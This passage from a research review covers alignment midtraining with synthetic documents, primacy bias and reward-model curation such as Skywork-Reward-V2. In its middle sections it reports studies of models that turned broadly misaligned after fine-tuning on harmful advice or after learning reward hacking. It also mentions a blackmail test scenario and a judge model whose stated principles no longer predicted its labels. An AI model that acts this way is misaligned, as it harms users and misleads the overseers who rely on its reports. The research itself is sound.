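The table also suggests that early documents may have a delayed benefit. Two models received the same good synthetic documents in midtraining, but one had also received five billion tokens of good documents earlier. The extra tokens did not help the base model, which scored 9.2%, compared with 6.0% without them. But after SFT and DPO, the model that had them scored 13.2%, compared with 24.2% for the other. This could be an effect of timing or simply of ten times as much data. It also appeared only with good documents. Post-training lowered the rate by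 22 to 28 points in all three models with bad documents, so the effects of early bad documents were no harder to remove.

*Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (Feng, Ghosal and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of timing separately from quantity in models of 135 million parameters. Each model made one pass over a collection of texts about music, and the researchers varied how much of it they mixed into general pretraining and how much they saved for a later stage. They then fine-tuned every model on chemistry. Models trained on more of the music texts early were worse at predicting such texts before the chemistry training but better after it, so a test before fine-tuning would have missed the advantage of early data. The experiment measured how well models predict text, though, and a disposition to behave well might not follow the same pattern.

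Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to values in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 600 billion tokens and began adding rewritten harmful texts and examples of refusals at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then, the models saw only safe text. With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the least likely to comply with harmful requests, although they had seen fewer safety examples than the model that started at once. Starting at once was best only with a search method that discards continuations the model predicts will be flagged as unsafe. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may need a general grasp of language before it can benefit from safety examples.

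Order can matter more for other kinds of learning. *Lasting Effects of Abstract Pretraining Beyond Perplexity* (2026) reports that training on abstract data improved question answering most when it came before ordinary text, and gave no average improvement when it came after. *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) describes a primacy bias that makes smaller models fit late data less well.

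Tice and colleagues did not train a model that received the documents only at the beginning of pretraining. A further experiment could give one model 500 million tokens of good examples in its first 50 billion tokens and another model the same examples, equally diluted, in its last 50 billion. If the first model still behaved better after identical post-training, that would be evidence of primacy.

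### Bad examples that ended below the baseline

After post-training, the model that trained on bad documents throughout did better than the model with no added documents, with a rate of 26.9% compared with 34.9%. The gap was wider with the prompt. The same reversal appeared on the textbook questions.

Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen many examples of bad behaviour represents it more distinctly, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. The models that received bad documents late ended at about 45%, well above the baseline, so they do not show this benefit, perhaps because it requires long exposure.

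The result could also be an accident of one run. Early in midtraining, the same model's rate of misaligned choices dropped substantially, even though bad documents made up as large a share of its data as before. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop and found no obvious error in their set-up. A full training run cost about $35,000, so they did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Their error margins come from rewording the questions and don't measure how much a second model trained in the same way would differ.

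Whatever the cause, a developer cannot assume that early data pushes the final assistant in the direction of its content.

### How much the questions measure

Choosing between two described actions is very different from carrying one out. Models of this size cannot complete the long tasks in which deception or sabotage would matter, and Tice and colleagues present their results as measures of what a model is inclined to choose.

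The documents also closely resemble the questions. Classic novels rewritten to include a kind and steadfast AI companion had far less effect than documents about specific high-stakes choices. On general personality tests, the models differed little in traits such as agreeableness. The good documents seem to have taught the models how an AI acts in a certain kind of dilemma more than they changed the models' character.

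The synthetic documents also did not protect the models from later harmful data. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned four of the finished assistants on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about sport. All four, including the one trained on good documents, then became harmful on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. Unlike SFT and DPO, this training contradicted the prior and overrode it.

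The researchers released their models, so a test on rewards would be fairly easy to set up. One could build a reward model on the base trained with good documents and another on the base trained with bad ones, train both on the same human comparisons of how an AI should act, and track the gap between them, much as Christian and colleagues did with Llama and Gemma.

### Elasticity

Part of Tice and colleagues' motivation was a theory that language models tend to revert towards their pretrained behaviour. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment* and divide it into resistance and rebound. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original behaviour, and rebound is the tendency of a more thoroughly aligned model to return to its pretrained behaviour faster when later training pushes against its alignment.

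Their argument starts from the fact that a model which predicts text well can also compress it into fewer bits. Training on several datasets then amounts to compressing them together with limited capacity, and the largest dataset has the most influence on the result. When a small amount of new data disturbs the model, its fit to each older dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. Ji and colleagues compare this to springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches a stiff spring less than a soft one:

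F ∝ |Dᵢ| × ΔKL(model ‖ Dᵢ)

Here |Dᵢ| is the size of dataset i, which corresponds to the spring's stiffness, and ΔKL is the change in the distance between the model's behaviour and that dataset. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the alignment data, the same disturbance would damage the model's fit to the alignment data a thousand times as much as its fit to the pretraining data.

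The theorem treats the model as trained on all the datasets combined, so their order has no effect. Pretraining has the most influence because it uses the most data, just as the larger set of comparisons had more influence in the earlier worked example. Elasticity is therefore a theory about the amount of data, and evidence for it is not evidence of primacy bias.

To measure resistance, Ji and colleagues saved three checkpoints during SFT, then trained earlier checkpoints on answers from later ones and later checkpoints on answers from earlier ones. Training later checkpoints on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which they interpret as a pull towards the pretrained model. Some of the gaps were tiny, such as 0.2320 against 0.2327. The two directions also use different text, so the loss may be lower simply because an earlier checkpoint's answers are easier to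 predict.

To test for rebound, they fine-tuned models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers or positive film reviews, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe answers or negative reviews. Models trained on more of the first dataset scored higher at first but fell faster and ended lower. The initial drop was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But because the second dataset opposed the first, part of the fall is ordinary learning from new examples. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) builds on the theory and identifies the examples that conflict most with an aligned model's predictions as the most likely to cause a return to earlier behaviour.

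Tice and colleagues tested for elasticity, the tendency of a model to return to its earlier behaviour when it is trained further. They trained their finished assistants on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python problems unrelated to safety, and the models stayed near the rates they had after post-training. An early draft of the paper had reported a drift back towards the base rates, but the drift did not reappear when the researchers repeated the test with more data and a slightly different mix. This does not refute the rebound that Ji and colleagues observed, because the added data were neutral and did not train against the models' post-training. But it does suggest that further training alone need not restore an old prior.

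### Larger models and reinforcement learning

Before these experiments, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, had argued that pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's alignment, much smaller than that of either alignment training or reinforcement learning on tasks. Tice and colleagues used no reinforcement learning, so they left that claim largely untested.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) tested this by training a model about the size of o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the good documents, and a copy of it on as many tokens of the bad ones. OpenAI then trained both models, and a third that had received neither set, with SFT and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning. It left out safety training so that the effect of the documents would not be hidden.

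On the multiple-choice questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than in the original study. In conversations designed to reveal deception, harmful advice and similar faults, the models trained on good and bad documents mostly scored similarly, and at least as high as the model trained on neither. The model trained on bad documents did better than the one trained on good documents on a test of concern for human well-being, but worse in a blackmail scenario. In tasks where the model acted as an agent, the three were indistinguishable on average.

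Both sets of documents may simply have made questions of alignment more prominent to the model. That would explain why each could help, and it fits the reversal that Tice and colleagues found with bad examples. OpenAI cautions that it tried only one kind of document, and that more text or an earlier start might work better.

Other kinds of document have done better. According to Baines, Bostock and colleagues, *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on documents about Anthropic's constitution improved its conduct in unfamiliar agent tasks, and that the improvement could last through reinforcement learning.

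Synthetic documents seem less effective when they have to replace an association the model already has. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) trained a model on documents that present reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a task's scoring) as acceptable, hoping that if the model later learned to hack, it would not become harmful in other ways. The model did describe hacking favourably, but it still became broadly misaligned after reinforcement learning taught it to hack. Telling the model during reinforcement learning that hacking was acceptable prevented this.

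### 164 examples against 190 million tokens

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock et al., 2026) is the most direct test of whether later data can overturn a prior from synthetic documents. It uses an invented world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models trained on documents about clerks who follow a charter, which ranks crews by fairness and never mentions cost. Others trained on documents about clerks who choose the cheapest crew.

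Next, every model trained on 8,192 example assignments in which following the charter and minimising cost led to the same choice, so the examples taught the task without favouring either motive. When the two motives conflicted in later test cases, the models' choices depended on which documents they had trained on. GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, followed the charter 90% of the time after charter documents and chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after the other documents.

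Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with cases that favoured the opposite motive. The charter-trained model now followed the charter 13% of the time, and the cost-trained model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time. Each model had trained on 190 million tokens of midtraining data, so the 164 short examples had far more influence per token. This was presumably because they showed the decision itself in the form the model would later face, and because nothing else in the fine-tuning data was relevant to the conflict.

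Elasticity could explain why the charter-trained model changed more completely. Ordinary text often supports choosing the cheapest offer, so a disturbed model might return to doing that. But no ordinary text describes the invented charter, so a return to pretraining can't easily explain why the cost-trained model shifted too, toward the charter.

The result is strong evidence against lock-in in this setting, and the pattern held across three models and up to a billion tokens of midtraining. But the setting is artificial, and most conditions were run only once. A program generated the corrections, and unlike real human judgements, they all pointed the same way.

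The same sensitivity is a problem for a developer who wants a good prior to last. Small errors in later data or a change of training method could undo it. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised the rate of charter-following by 34% over a control model when the model learned the task through SFT, but by only 8% when it learned through reinforcement learning, even though the examples still favoured neither motive.

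The change did not show up in conversation. After seeing the 164 contrary examples, the charter-trained model could still recite the charter, and it claimed to prefer rules to profit about as often as the model that had not seen them. If a developer used such a model as a judge, its stated principles would poorly predict its labels. A better check would be to compare its labels with human labels on cases where the two motives conflict.

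## Experiments on whether networks favour early data

The order of evidence doesn't matter when all of it is pooled, but the data a neural network trains on first may affect how well it learns later. Researchers call a lasting disadvantage from early data primacy bias. The clearest cases are reinforcement learning agents that train repeatedly on a small amount of early experience. In simple image networks, the effect shrinks as the network grows. Reward models are large and usually train on their preference data only once or twice, so they may be less prone to it. But the closest tests of training on machine preferences and then human ones use small statistical models instead of neural networks.

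### Agents that trained too long on their first data

Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, described a tendency of agents to overfit early experience, which damages their later learning. They trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, using an algorithm that normally updates its networks once per step. In a test they call heavy priming, the agent collected 100 data points, updated its networks 100,000 times on them, and then returned to normal training. It still had not recovered after almost a million new data points.

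An agent that moves badly also collects poor data, so this failure could partly reflect a lack of useful data. A second experiment tested this in a milder case. Nikishin and colleagues ran an agent with nine updates per step, and it performed poorly. They then gave its stored experience to a new agent with fresh weights, which improved rapidly and approached the best possible performance. The first agent had therefore collected good enough data, but its networks could no longer learn from it.

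The proposed remedy is to reset part of the agent at intervals. Each reset gives the last few layers of the agent's networks new random weights, or the whole network if it is small, but keeps the stored experience. Resets raised the average scores of three algorithms by 26% to 34%. The benefit grew with the number of updates per step, and at 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled one algorithm's score. Clearing the stored experience at each reset badly hurt performance.

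A reset removes the extra influence that early data gain from coming first, but the agent keeps those data and continues to learn from them. A developer who restarts a reward model and retrains it on machine and human labels together should therefore expect roughly the pooled result from the earlier worked example, in which the machine labels' bias is diluted but still present.

### Loss of plasticity

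Later research focuses less on what the network saw first and more on its general ability to keep learning, known as plasticity. In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define plasticity loss by comparing a network already trained on other tasks with one that starts from random weights. Both train on the same final task, and the first network has lost plasticity if it ends with a higher loss than the second.

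Their survey reports that researchers have moved from the idea of early overfitting to faults they can measure inside a network:

- Some units die, which means that they output zero for every input. No gradient passes through a dead unit, so training cannot easily revive it.
- The weights grow, which can make training unstable.
- The network's features become less diverse, so it represents dissimilar inputs in similar ways and struggles to give them different values.

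These faults often occur together, and Klein and colleagues caution that some may be symptoms rather than causes. They also think that making many updates per data point worsens the problem but isn't its main cause, because agents with ordinary update rates lose plasticity too. In one study they describe, normalizing the features in part of the network let agents that had overfitted to a few early samples match agents that had not. The damage from heavy priming can therefore be avoided even when an agent sees bad data first.

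These faults would make a reward model learn poorly from human labels of any kind, but they would not by themselves make it adopt a language model's earlier preference for tactful answers.

### Measuring primacy in networks of different sizes

Harwani and Zheng set out to measure how primacy bias changes with size in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They train two copies of a network. One begins with the target data, on which they will test both, and the other begins with different data. Both then train on the same mixture, which consists mostly of target data. Primacy sensitivity is the gap that remains between them:

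Δ(N) = limit, as t grows, of [loss(other data first, t) − loss(target first, t)]

Here N is the number of parameters, t is the number of training steps, and both losses are measured on the target data. If the final error rate is 8% for the network that began with other data and 5% for the one that didn't, the sensitivity is 3 percentage points.

Harwani and Zheng first used small image classifiers on datasets of digits, clothing and Japanese characters. They also gave real images random labels, which a network can only memorize. The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and the second 120,000, with a batch of newly mislabelled images at every fourth update. Small networks that began with random labels made substantially more errors at the end than those that began with correct ones. The gap was much smaller in wider networks and almost zero in the widest. Even the small networks had enough capacity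 to learn the task well when they started with correct labels.

By the end, the networks had mostly stopped giving the random labels they had memorized, although the early data had made later learning harder. A reward model with this kind of bias might fit human preferences less accurately without keeping the machine's preferences.

Harwani and Zheng looked for a mechanism by comparing the units most active on the early data after the first phase with those most active on the target data after the second. They measured overlap as the number of units in both groups divided by the number in at least one. Overlap generally fell as network size increased, as did primacy sensitivity, which suggests that larger networks can learn the target with units that the early data had used less. The evidence is only correlational, and with the strictest definition of "most active", overlap rose again in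 larger networks.

### Language models of up to a billion parameters

The effect persisted in the language models, which had 100 million, 500 million and a billion parameters. Harwani and Zheng trained some on English for the first half of training and others on code, mathematical text, German or Finnish. In the second half, every model received three batches of English for each batch of the other data. At all three sizes, the models that began with other data predicted English less well at the end. The effect also appeared when they reversed the roles, starting with English and testing on the other data, which is closer to common practice.

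Larger models received more data, so a billion-parameter model had more to learn as well as more capacity, but the amount of data grew more slowly than model size. By the figures in the paper's appendix, the smallest models trained on about 2.9 bytes of text per parameter and the largest on about 1.4. An equal shortage of capacity therefore probably doesn't explain why the effect persisted in the larger models.

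A simpler explanation is that the two groups saw different amounts of English. The table shows the share of training batches in English, calculated from the experiment's design. Its last row includes Harwani and Zheng's remedy, which adds some English to the first half.

| Training | First half | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| English first | 100% | 75% | 87.5% |
| Other data first | 0% | 75% | 37.5% |
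| Other data first, with early exposure | 30% | 82.5% | 56% |

The models that began with English trained on 2.3 times as much English as those that began with other data. Harwani and Zheng report that learning had largely levelled off by the end of each half, which would make this difference less important. But language models usually keep improving with far more text than these received, so the quantity of English could explain much of the gap. Training a fresh model on the second half alone would help test this, because it would train on exactly as much English as the model that began with other data. Compared with that baseline, early training on code might help.

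### Mixing later data into early training

Harwani and Zheng call their remedy Exposure Therapy. At each step, with a fixed probability, training replaces the scheduled batch with one drawn from a sample of the later data. The sample also stays in the later stage, so the method needs no extra data or steps. For the language models, they set the probability to 30% and used a sample containing a tenth of the English data.

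The billion-parameter models that began with other data all learned English better with this exposure, and their average performance across English and the other data also improved. But they also saw 50% more English batches than the same models without the exposure, though many of these batches repeated the same text. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from seeing English early.

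Among small text classifiers, the smallest needed exposure to the target in 20% to 30% of batches to reach 90% of the accuracy of a model trained on the target from the start, while larger ones needed little or none. Exposure also had less effect when later training contained none of the early kind of data. In that version, 100-million-parameter models began with English, and exposure barely changed what they learned about code or mathematics, although it still helped with German and Finnish.

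A developer who plans to train on machine preferences and then human ones could try the same method by mixing some of the human comparisons into the first stage. This would take almost no extra effort, since the same comparisons could be reused later. Apart from any effect on primacy, it might also help because a reward model trained on some human judgements from early on is less likely to develop a large error.

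### Traces of training order

A network can retain information about the order of its training without learning any worse. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts about 16,000 famous people, one set after another. They had replaced the people's names with invented ones so that the model could not recognize them from pretraining. They then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activity, to tell names in the first set from names in the last. The probe was right more than 90% of the time on names that were not in its training data.

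Next, they trained the model for 30 more passes over all six sets shuffled together. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for keeping track of the original order, yet new probes still identified the right set about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest that training puts no pressure on the model to erase a distinction that does not interfere with the task.

A probe can detect information that has no effect on the model's answers, so this trace is not in itself a behavioural bias. After further fine-tuning, the model could report a name's training stage with about 80% accuracy, but Krasheninnikov and colleagues do not claim that it uses this information in ordinary answers. The six sets described different people and did not contradict one another, so the experiment did not test whether the model favours an early fact over a conflicting later one. To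 test for a bias, one could teach the model two birthplaces for the same person at different stages and see which it gives after mixed training. Even if the model uses the trace, it might favour recent facts over early ones.

### How far this applies to reward models

Several conditions that seem to produce primacy bias are weak or absent when a reward model is trained in the usual way. *Mind the Model, Not the Agent* (2023) notes that the bias often appears when a network is updated many times per data point, but developers commonly train reward models with a single pass through the preference data. Reinforcement-learning agents also learn from their own changing estimates of future reward, and fitting large, shifting numbers can damage a network. A Bradley-Terry reward model instead learns from fixed labels, and its task resembles classification, which Klein and colleagues describe as easier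 for networks to learn.

Larger networks may also be better able to learn from later data. A comparison's label carries at most one bit of information, so the 77,000 labels in the Skywork data that Christian and colleagues used would fit in less than 10 kilobytes. The reward models trained on them had two to three billion parameters. If the image results carry over, they should have ample spare capacity for later preferences. But the image networks started from random weights and learned to classify pictures, while reward models start from pretrained weights and often adjust only a small part of them. Klein and colleagues also describe image classifiers that generalized worse after early training on a small subset, even when they later saw the complete dataset. Primacy bias in reward models is therefore probably weak, but these experiments do not test it.

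The robot reward in RL-SaLLM-F is more likely to show a bias towards early data, because its small network starts from random weights and is trained on its least reliable labels first.

In ordinary training, the greater risk may be that the latest data count for too much. Suppose a reward model has a single adjustable number g, the score of a blunt answer minus that of a tactful one. Each comparison changes it by

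g ← g + η × (label − sigmoid(g))

where the label is 1 if the blunt answer wins and 0 if it loses, and η is the learning rate. As in the earlier worked count, 1,000 machine comparisons favour bluntness 40% of the time and 5,000 human ones 70% of the time. Start the model at the machine's 40% and train it once on the human comparisons with η = 0.01. On average, it ends at about 70%, compared with 65% under pooling. If the human comparisons come first and the machine ones last, it ends at about 43%.

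This advantage depends on the learning rate. The machine-first model ends at only 61% if the developer divides the rate by ten for the human stage, and at 43% if they divide it by a hundred. An early preference can therefore survive because the later steps are too small, even if the network has lost no plasticity. In that case, a higher learning rate or longer training can correct the preference without a reset.

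### Machine preferences first, human choices second

*Jump Start or False Start?* (Bayley, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest direct test. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that recommends an option, records whether the person chose it, and updates its estimates. Bayley and colleagues first trained the bandit on choices simulated by a language model, then ran it on real survey choices about vaccines, immigration or travel. They compared its number of mistakes with that of a bandit that started without data.

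They also flipped some of the simulated choices at random. Like the random judge errors discussed earlier, this weakens a preference, and reverses it once more than half the choices are flipped. When the language model's preferences resembled people's, the early data reduced mistakes with up to about 30% of the choices flipped, lost their advantage at around 40%, and did harm beyond 50%. When its preferences differed systematically from people's, the early data could do harm even with no choices flipped.

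This harm is not primacy bias, because the bandit stores its evidence in running sums and would reach the same estimate from the same observations in any order. Wrong early data can still outweigh the first human choices, and they affect which options the bandit recommends and learns about next. Bayley and colleagues counted mistakes over the whole run, including early ones, so that count can't show whether the final estimates were still biased.

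Arcanjo, Li and Stein (2026), in *Agentic-Priors*, used a language model's expectations directly as the prior in a small Bayesian model of a person's choices. They asked the language model, for example, how much a Swiss traveller would pay to save an hour. Before the Bayesian model was fitted to any real choices, this prior made its predictions 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed prior did, across seven datasets. After one real choice, the accuracy advantage was gone on three datasets, though the prior still gave better-calibrated probabilities. On three others, an advantage of two to four points remained at the last step that every participant reached.

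How quickly people's choices could correct the prior also depended on how certain the language model said it was. When Arcanjo and colleagues asked it for a plausible range around each answer, the ranges were far too narrow. On the dataset where they tested this, they had to make the ranges about 16 times wider before the model learned as fast as it did with a fixed, broad range. An overconfident prior slows correction in the same way as a large set of synthetic comparisons at full weight, and again the order of the data is not the cause.

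Developers train neural reward models in stages. *Command A* (2025), the technical report on a model from the company Cohere, describes a first stage that used about 4 million lower-quality pairs, relabelled by a group of reward models. A second stage used about 350,000 better pairs, with labels drawn partly from human preferences. The reward model scored 92.7% on RewardBench after both stages, but that score alone can't show how the opposite order would have performed. The second stage also had a peak learning rate 13 times lower, although its smaller batches allowed more updates for the same number of examples.

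How Cohere sorted the data could matter more than the order of the stages. When the reward models' label for a pair conflicted with a human annotation, Cohere moved the pair to the first stage. This removed from the second stage some of the disagreements that could have corrected a bias the reward models shared.

Other studies combine human and machine preferences without comparing orders. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, trained assistants on a mixture of the two in a single run. A language-model judge preferred a Llama model's summaries to reference summaries 52% to 56% of the time when the model was trained on mixed data. The figure was 59% for the best version trained on only human data and 72% for the best trained on only synthetic data. Mixing the two sources did not combine their strengths here, but training on one after the other might have a different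 effect.

*SAIL* (2026), a self-training method for image generators, gives an example of a model forgetting its early data, the opposite of that data becoming fixed. When the developers left human preference pairs out of the later rounds, the model became less accurate at judging preferences.

For neural reward models, the closest evidence is still the scrambled-symbol experiment by Askell and colleagues, which showed slower learning but not a permanent effect. A direct test would be to train four reward models from the same base model at the same constant learning rate, using machine and human labels that disagree. One would be trained on the machine labels first, another on the human labels first, a third on a shuffled mixture of both, and a fourth on the human labels alone. Primacy bias would be the likely explanation if the machine-first model still agreed with the machine labels more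 than the shuffled-mixture model did, even after training on the human labels until its scores stopped changing.

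## Skywork-Reward-V2: human labels used to correct machine labels

In 2025 Skywork AI collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets and used human labels to find and correct the unreliable ones. Language models had written prompts or responses for more than 99% of the pairs. *Skywork-Reward-V2* describes the process and the eight resulting reward models. The number of pairs people checked was at most about 2% of the number in the final training set, but the reward models improved much more with human help than when models did all the checking.

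The corrections changed the labels but not the model-written responses, whereas the Gemini team removed inherited traits by replacing a teacher's answers. The final reward models also started from ordinary Llama and Qwen assistants, not from a reward model that had already learned the bad labels. The study therefore tests whether people can correct a machine-labelled dataset, which is easier than correcting a reward a model has already learned.

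### From a small checked set to a million pairs

The researchers began with about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork dataset that Christian and colleagues later used. Language models wrote notes on each pair, including how subjective the choice was and what a good answer should do. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then used these notes to judge pairs. They could search the web and consult models such as GPT-4o, but had to make the final decision themselves. The researchers call the human labels gold and the model labels silver.

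Eight rounds followed, covering fewer than a million pairs in total. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model on silver labels and tested it on gold ones. They then searched the unchecked data for pairs similar to those the model had judged wrongly or with little confidence. The number they retrieved for each gold pair depended on p, the probability the model gave that the response people preferred would win. They retrieved eight similar pairs if p was 0.5 or less, and 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if it was higher. A group of language models labelled these pairs by vote, with similar human-labelled pairs in the prompt as examples. People also continued to add gold labels.

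The researchers put the number of fully human-verified pairs below 500,000. They also report 2,000 to 3,000 annotations a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. That is about as many pairs as it took to narrow the gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models. At the researchers' estimate of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, these annotations would cost between $8,000 and $82,000.

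### Why labelling near the errors helps

Suppose 2% of the unchecked pairs contrast a blunt answer with a tactful one. People favour the blunt answer in 70% of these, but a reward model always gives the tactful answer a 90% chance of being preferred. On the other pairs it is also 90% confident and is right 90% of the time.

Suppose people label 1,000 random pairs. Only 20 contrast bluntness with tact, and the reward model gets 14 of them wrong. If the search always finds pairs of the same kind as the one it starts from, it returns 112 new contrasts between bluntness and tact for the 14 errors and six for the six correct predictions. It returns 1,666 pairs for the other 980. Contrasts between bluntness and tact now make up 6.6% of the new pairs to label, more than three times their 2% share of the random sample.

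In the earlier example, 500 direct human comparisons made a biased reward neutral. A random sample would need 25,000 labels to include 500 such comparisons. At the higher share of direct comparisons, about 7,600 labels would be enough, plus the 1,000 in the test set.

The new pairs need their own labels. All 14 of the original errors favour bluntness, so training on those alone would push the reward well past 70%.

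Skywork's models did most of the labelling at this step, so the correction also depended on whether the human examples in the prompt could overcome the models' own leanings. The researchers did not compare this search with random selection using the same number of labels, so it is unknown how much the search itself contributed.

The method also needs a test set that includes examples of the problem. If pairs contrasting bluntness with tact made up only 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 would include none 37% of the time. Skywork's annotators prioritized objective, uncontroversial pairs and discarded those they could not decide. They would probably have skipped many pairs that differed only in tact, and a larger sample would not have corrected for this.

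### Selecting millions of pairs by agreement

The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The researchers trained another reward model, called the gold model, on human-verified labels alone. They kept a pair if its original label matched the gold model's label and also matched the label from either the best first-stage reward model or the language-model judges. This produced 26 million curated pairs. For an experimental version of the largest model, they added discarded pairs with the labels reversed.

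The table shows the average score on seven benchmarks and the results on two tests relevant to bias. PPE Preference consists of human votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models. The hard subset of RM-Bench pairs a correct answer with a wrong one written in a more attractive style.

| Reward model | Seven-benchmark average | PPE Preference | RM-Bench, hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier Skywork model, 8B | 69.1 | 62.2 | 49.3 |
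| Best earlier open model, 70B | 73.8 | 64.2 | 54.0 |
| New model, 8B | 85.8 | 77.3 | 86.5 |
| New model, 8B, with reversed pairs | 88.6 | 79.8 | 93.5 |

The earlier 8B model did no better than chance when style favoured the wrong answer, so the new data removed most of a strong style bias.

The researchers also tested the labelling models as a combined judge. It did better than the best reward model on two benchmarks with objectively correct answers, but it scored 75.7 on PPE Preference, where the reward model scored 79.8. The reward model therefore came closer to human votes than the models that had labelled or screened most of its data.

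### Curation with and without people

The strongest evidence that human guidance helps comes from an experiment on an earlier version of the data. The researchers trained reward models on the pairs accumulated by each round and varied how they checked the labels. The table gives the models' average benchmark scores.

| Round | Unchecked | Checked by models only | Checked with human guidance | Human guidance, plus reversed pairs |
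|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 | 77.0 |
| 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 | 79.0 |
| 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 | 83.0 |

After eight rounds, reversing the rejected labels added 4 points with human guidance but only 0.3 without it. Reversing a label helps only if the original was wrong, so the models were apparently much worse at identifying wrong labels without that guidance.

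The models-only version still had some human influence. It used the same accumulated pairs, which the search had selected partly by testing against gold labels, and it filtered them with the best reward model from each round. A fully automatic process might have done worse.

However, the benefit of human labels depended more on careful checking than on simply having a person choose. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses improved the starting reward model by 0.4 points. Adding the model-written notes raised the gain to 1.1 points, and the full procedure, with search and language models as tools, raised it to 3.2. But the full procedure also gave models the most opportunity to influence the human labels.

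### Errors that an agreement filter keeps

To test the second-stage filter, the researchers had people check samples of its decisions. People agreed with 86% of its decisions to keep a label and 92% of its decisions to reverse one. The researchers conclude that the filter reduces systematic bias, but an average agreement rate cannot establish that. If people agreed with 86% of the labels across 25 million pairs, they would dispute about 3.5 million. If those labels err in the same direction, they would teach the reward model a bias.

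The same check shows that requiring two reward models to agree on a label can add little. When the researchers filtered with two older Skywork reward models, people agreed with 69% of the labels that one model kept, 72% of those that the other kept, and 71% of those that both kept. If half the original labels had been correct and the two models had made independent errors, the last figure would have been about 85%. The models shared errors even though one was built on Llama and the other on Gemma. Both had been trained on Skywork's preference data.

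*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found biases in both reward models and language-model judges, including an 89.5% preference for structured responses. Across all the biases tested, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. When a reward model and a judge both favour structure, checking one against the other will not reveal the mistakes this preference causes.

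A filter can also strengthen a bias. Suppose people compare 1,000 pairs of blunt and tactful answers, and 700 of their labels correctly favour the blunt one. If both reward models always prefer tact, the filter keeps the 300 tactful labels and rejects the rest. Reversing the rejected labels then makes all 1,000 favour tact. Even accurate reward models would distort the data, because they would keep the 700 blunt labels and reject the 300 that express a genuine minority view, making a preference held by 70% of people appear unanimous. The researchers acknowledge that their annotation procedure may not fully capture minority preferences.

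### Human, synthetic and combined preferences

General human guidance may also miss what people value in a particular field. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained reward models to judge how well a tutor responds to a student's mistake. They built 2,979 training pairs from human ratings of tutor responses on eight qualities, which they combined using weights they chose themselves. They also made 11,346 synthetic pairs by having Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite responses to make particular qualities better or worse. The table shows accuracy on 414 test pairs based on human comparisons.

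| Training data | Qwen 0.5B | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Synthetic | 69% | 68% | 69% |
| All of both | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Human ratings and 833 synthetic pairs about locating mistakes | 74% | 70% | 70% |

For the smallest model, 833 pairs on one important quality helped more than the whole synthetic set. The result is tentative because the gain did not appear in the larger models, and because Petukhova and Kochmar tried many combinations on the same 414 test pairs. With that number of pairs, each figure has a margin of error of more than four points.

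The 8B model from *Skywork-Reward-V2* scored 64% on this test, despite its high benchmark results. Voting among judges did not help much. On 337 of the human comparisons, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 64% to 66% individually and 67% when they voted. If their errors had been independent, a majority vote would have reached about 72%.

Banerjee and colleagues compared human and synthetic data at equal cost, using a language-model judge to score the results. Synthetic data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars, then levelled off. $13,000 of human data beat the best synthetic result for two of three base models on helpfulness, but for none on summarization. A human pair cost an estimated $1.30 and a synthetic helpfulness pair about one cent. At those prices, a developer who spends 95% of the budget on human data still gets almost seven synthetic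 pairs for each human one, so the synthetic pairs would dominate the mixture if all pairs were weighted equally.

A developer can avoid this by learning how much each example should count. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* combined human votes with labels from Gemini 3 Flash and adjusted each example's weight to improve performance on a small trusted set. The weighted mixture did better than both human data alone and the same mixture with equal weights. In effect, the method replaces Misra's single trust parameter with one for each example, although these weights can reflect only what the trusted set tests.

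### Estimating a judge's bias and subtracting it

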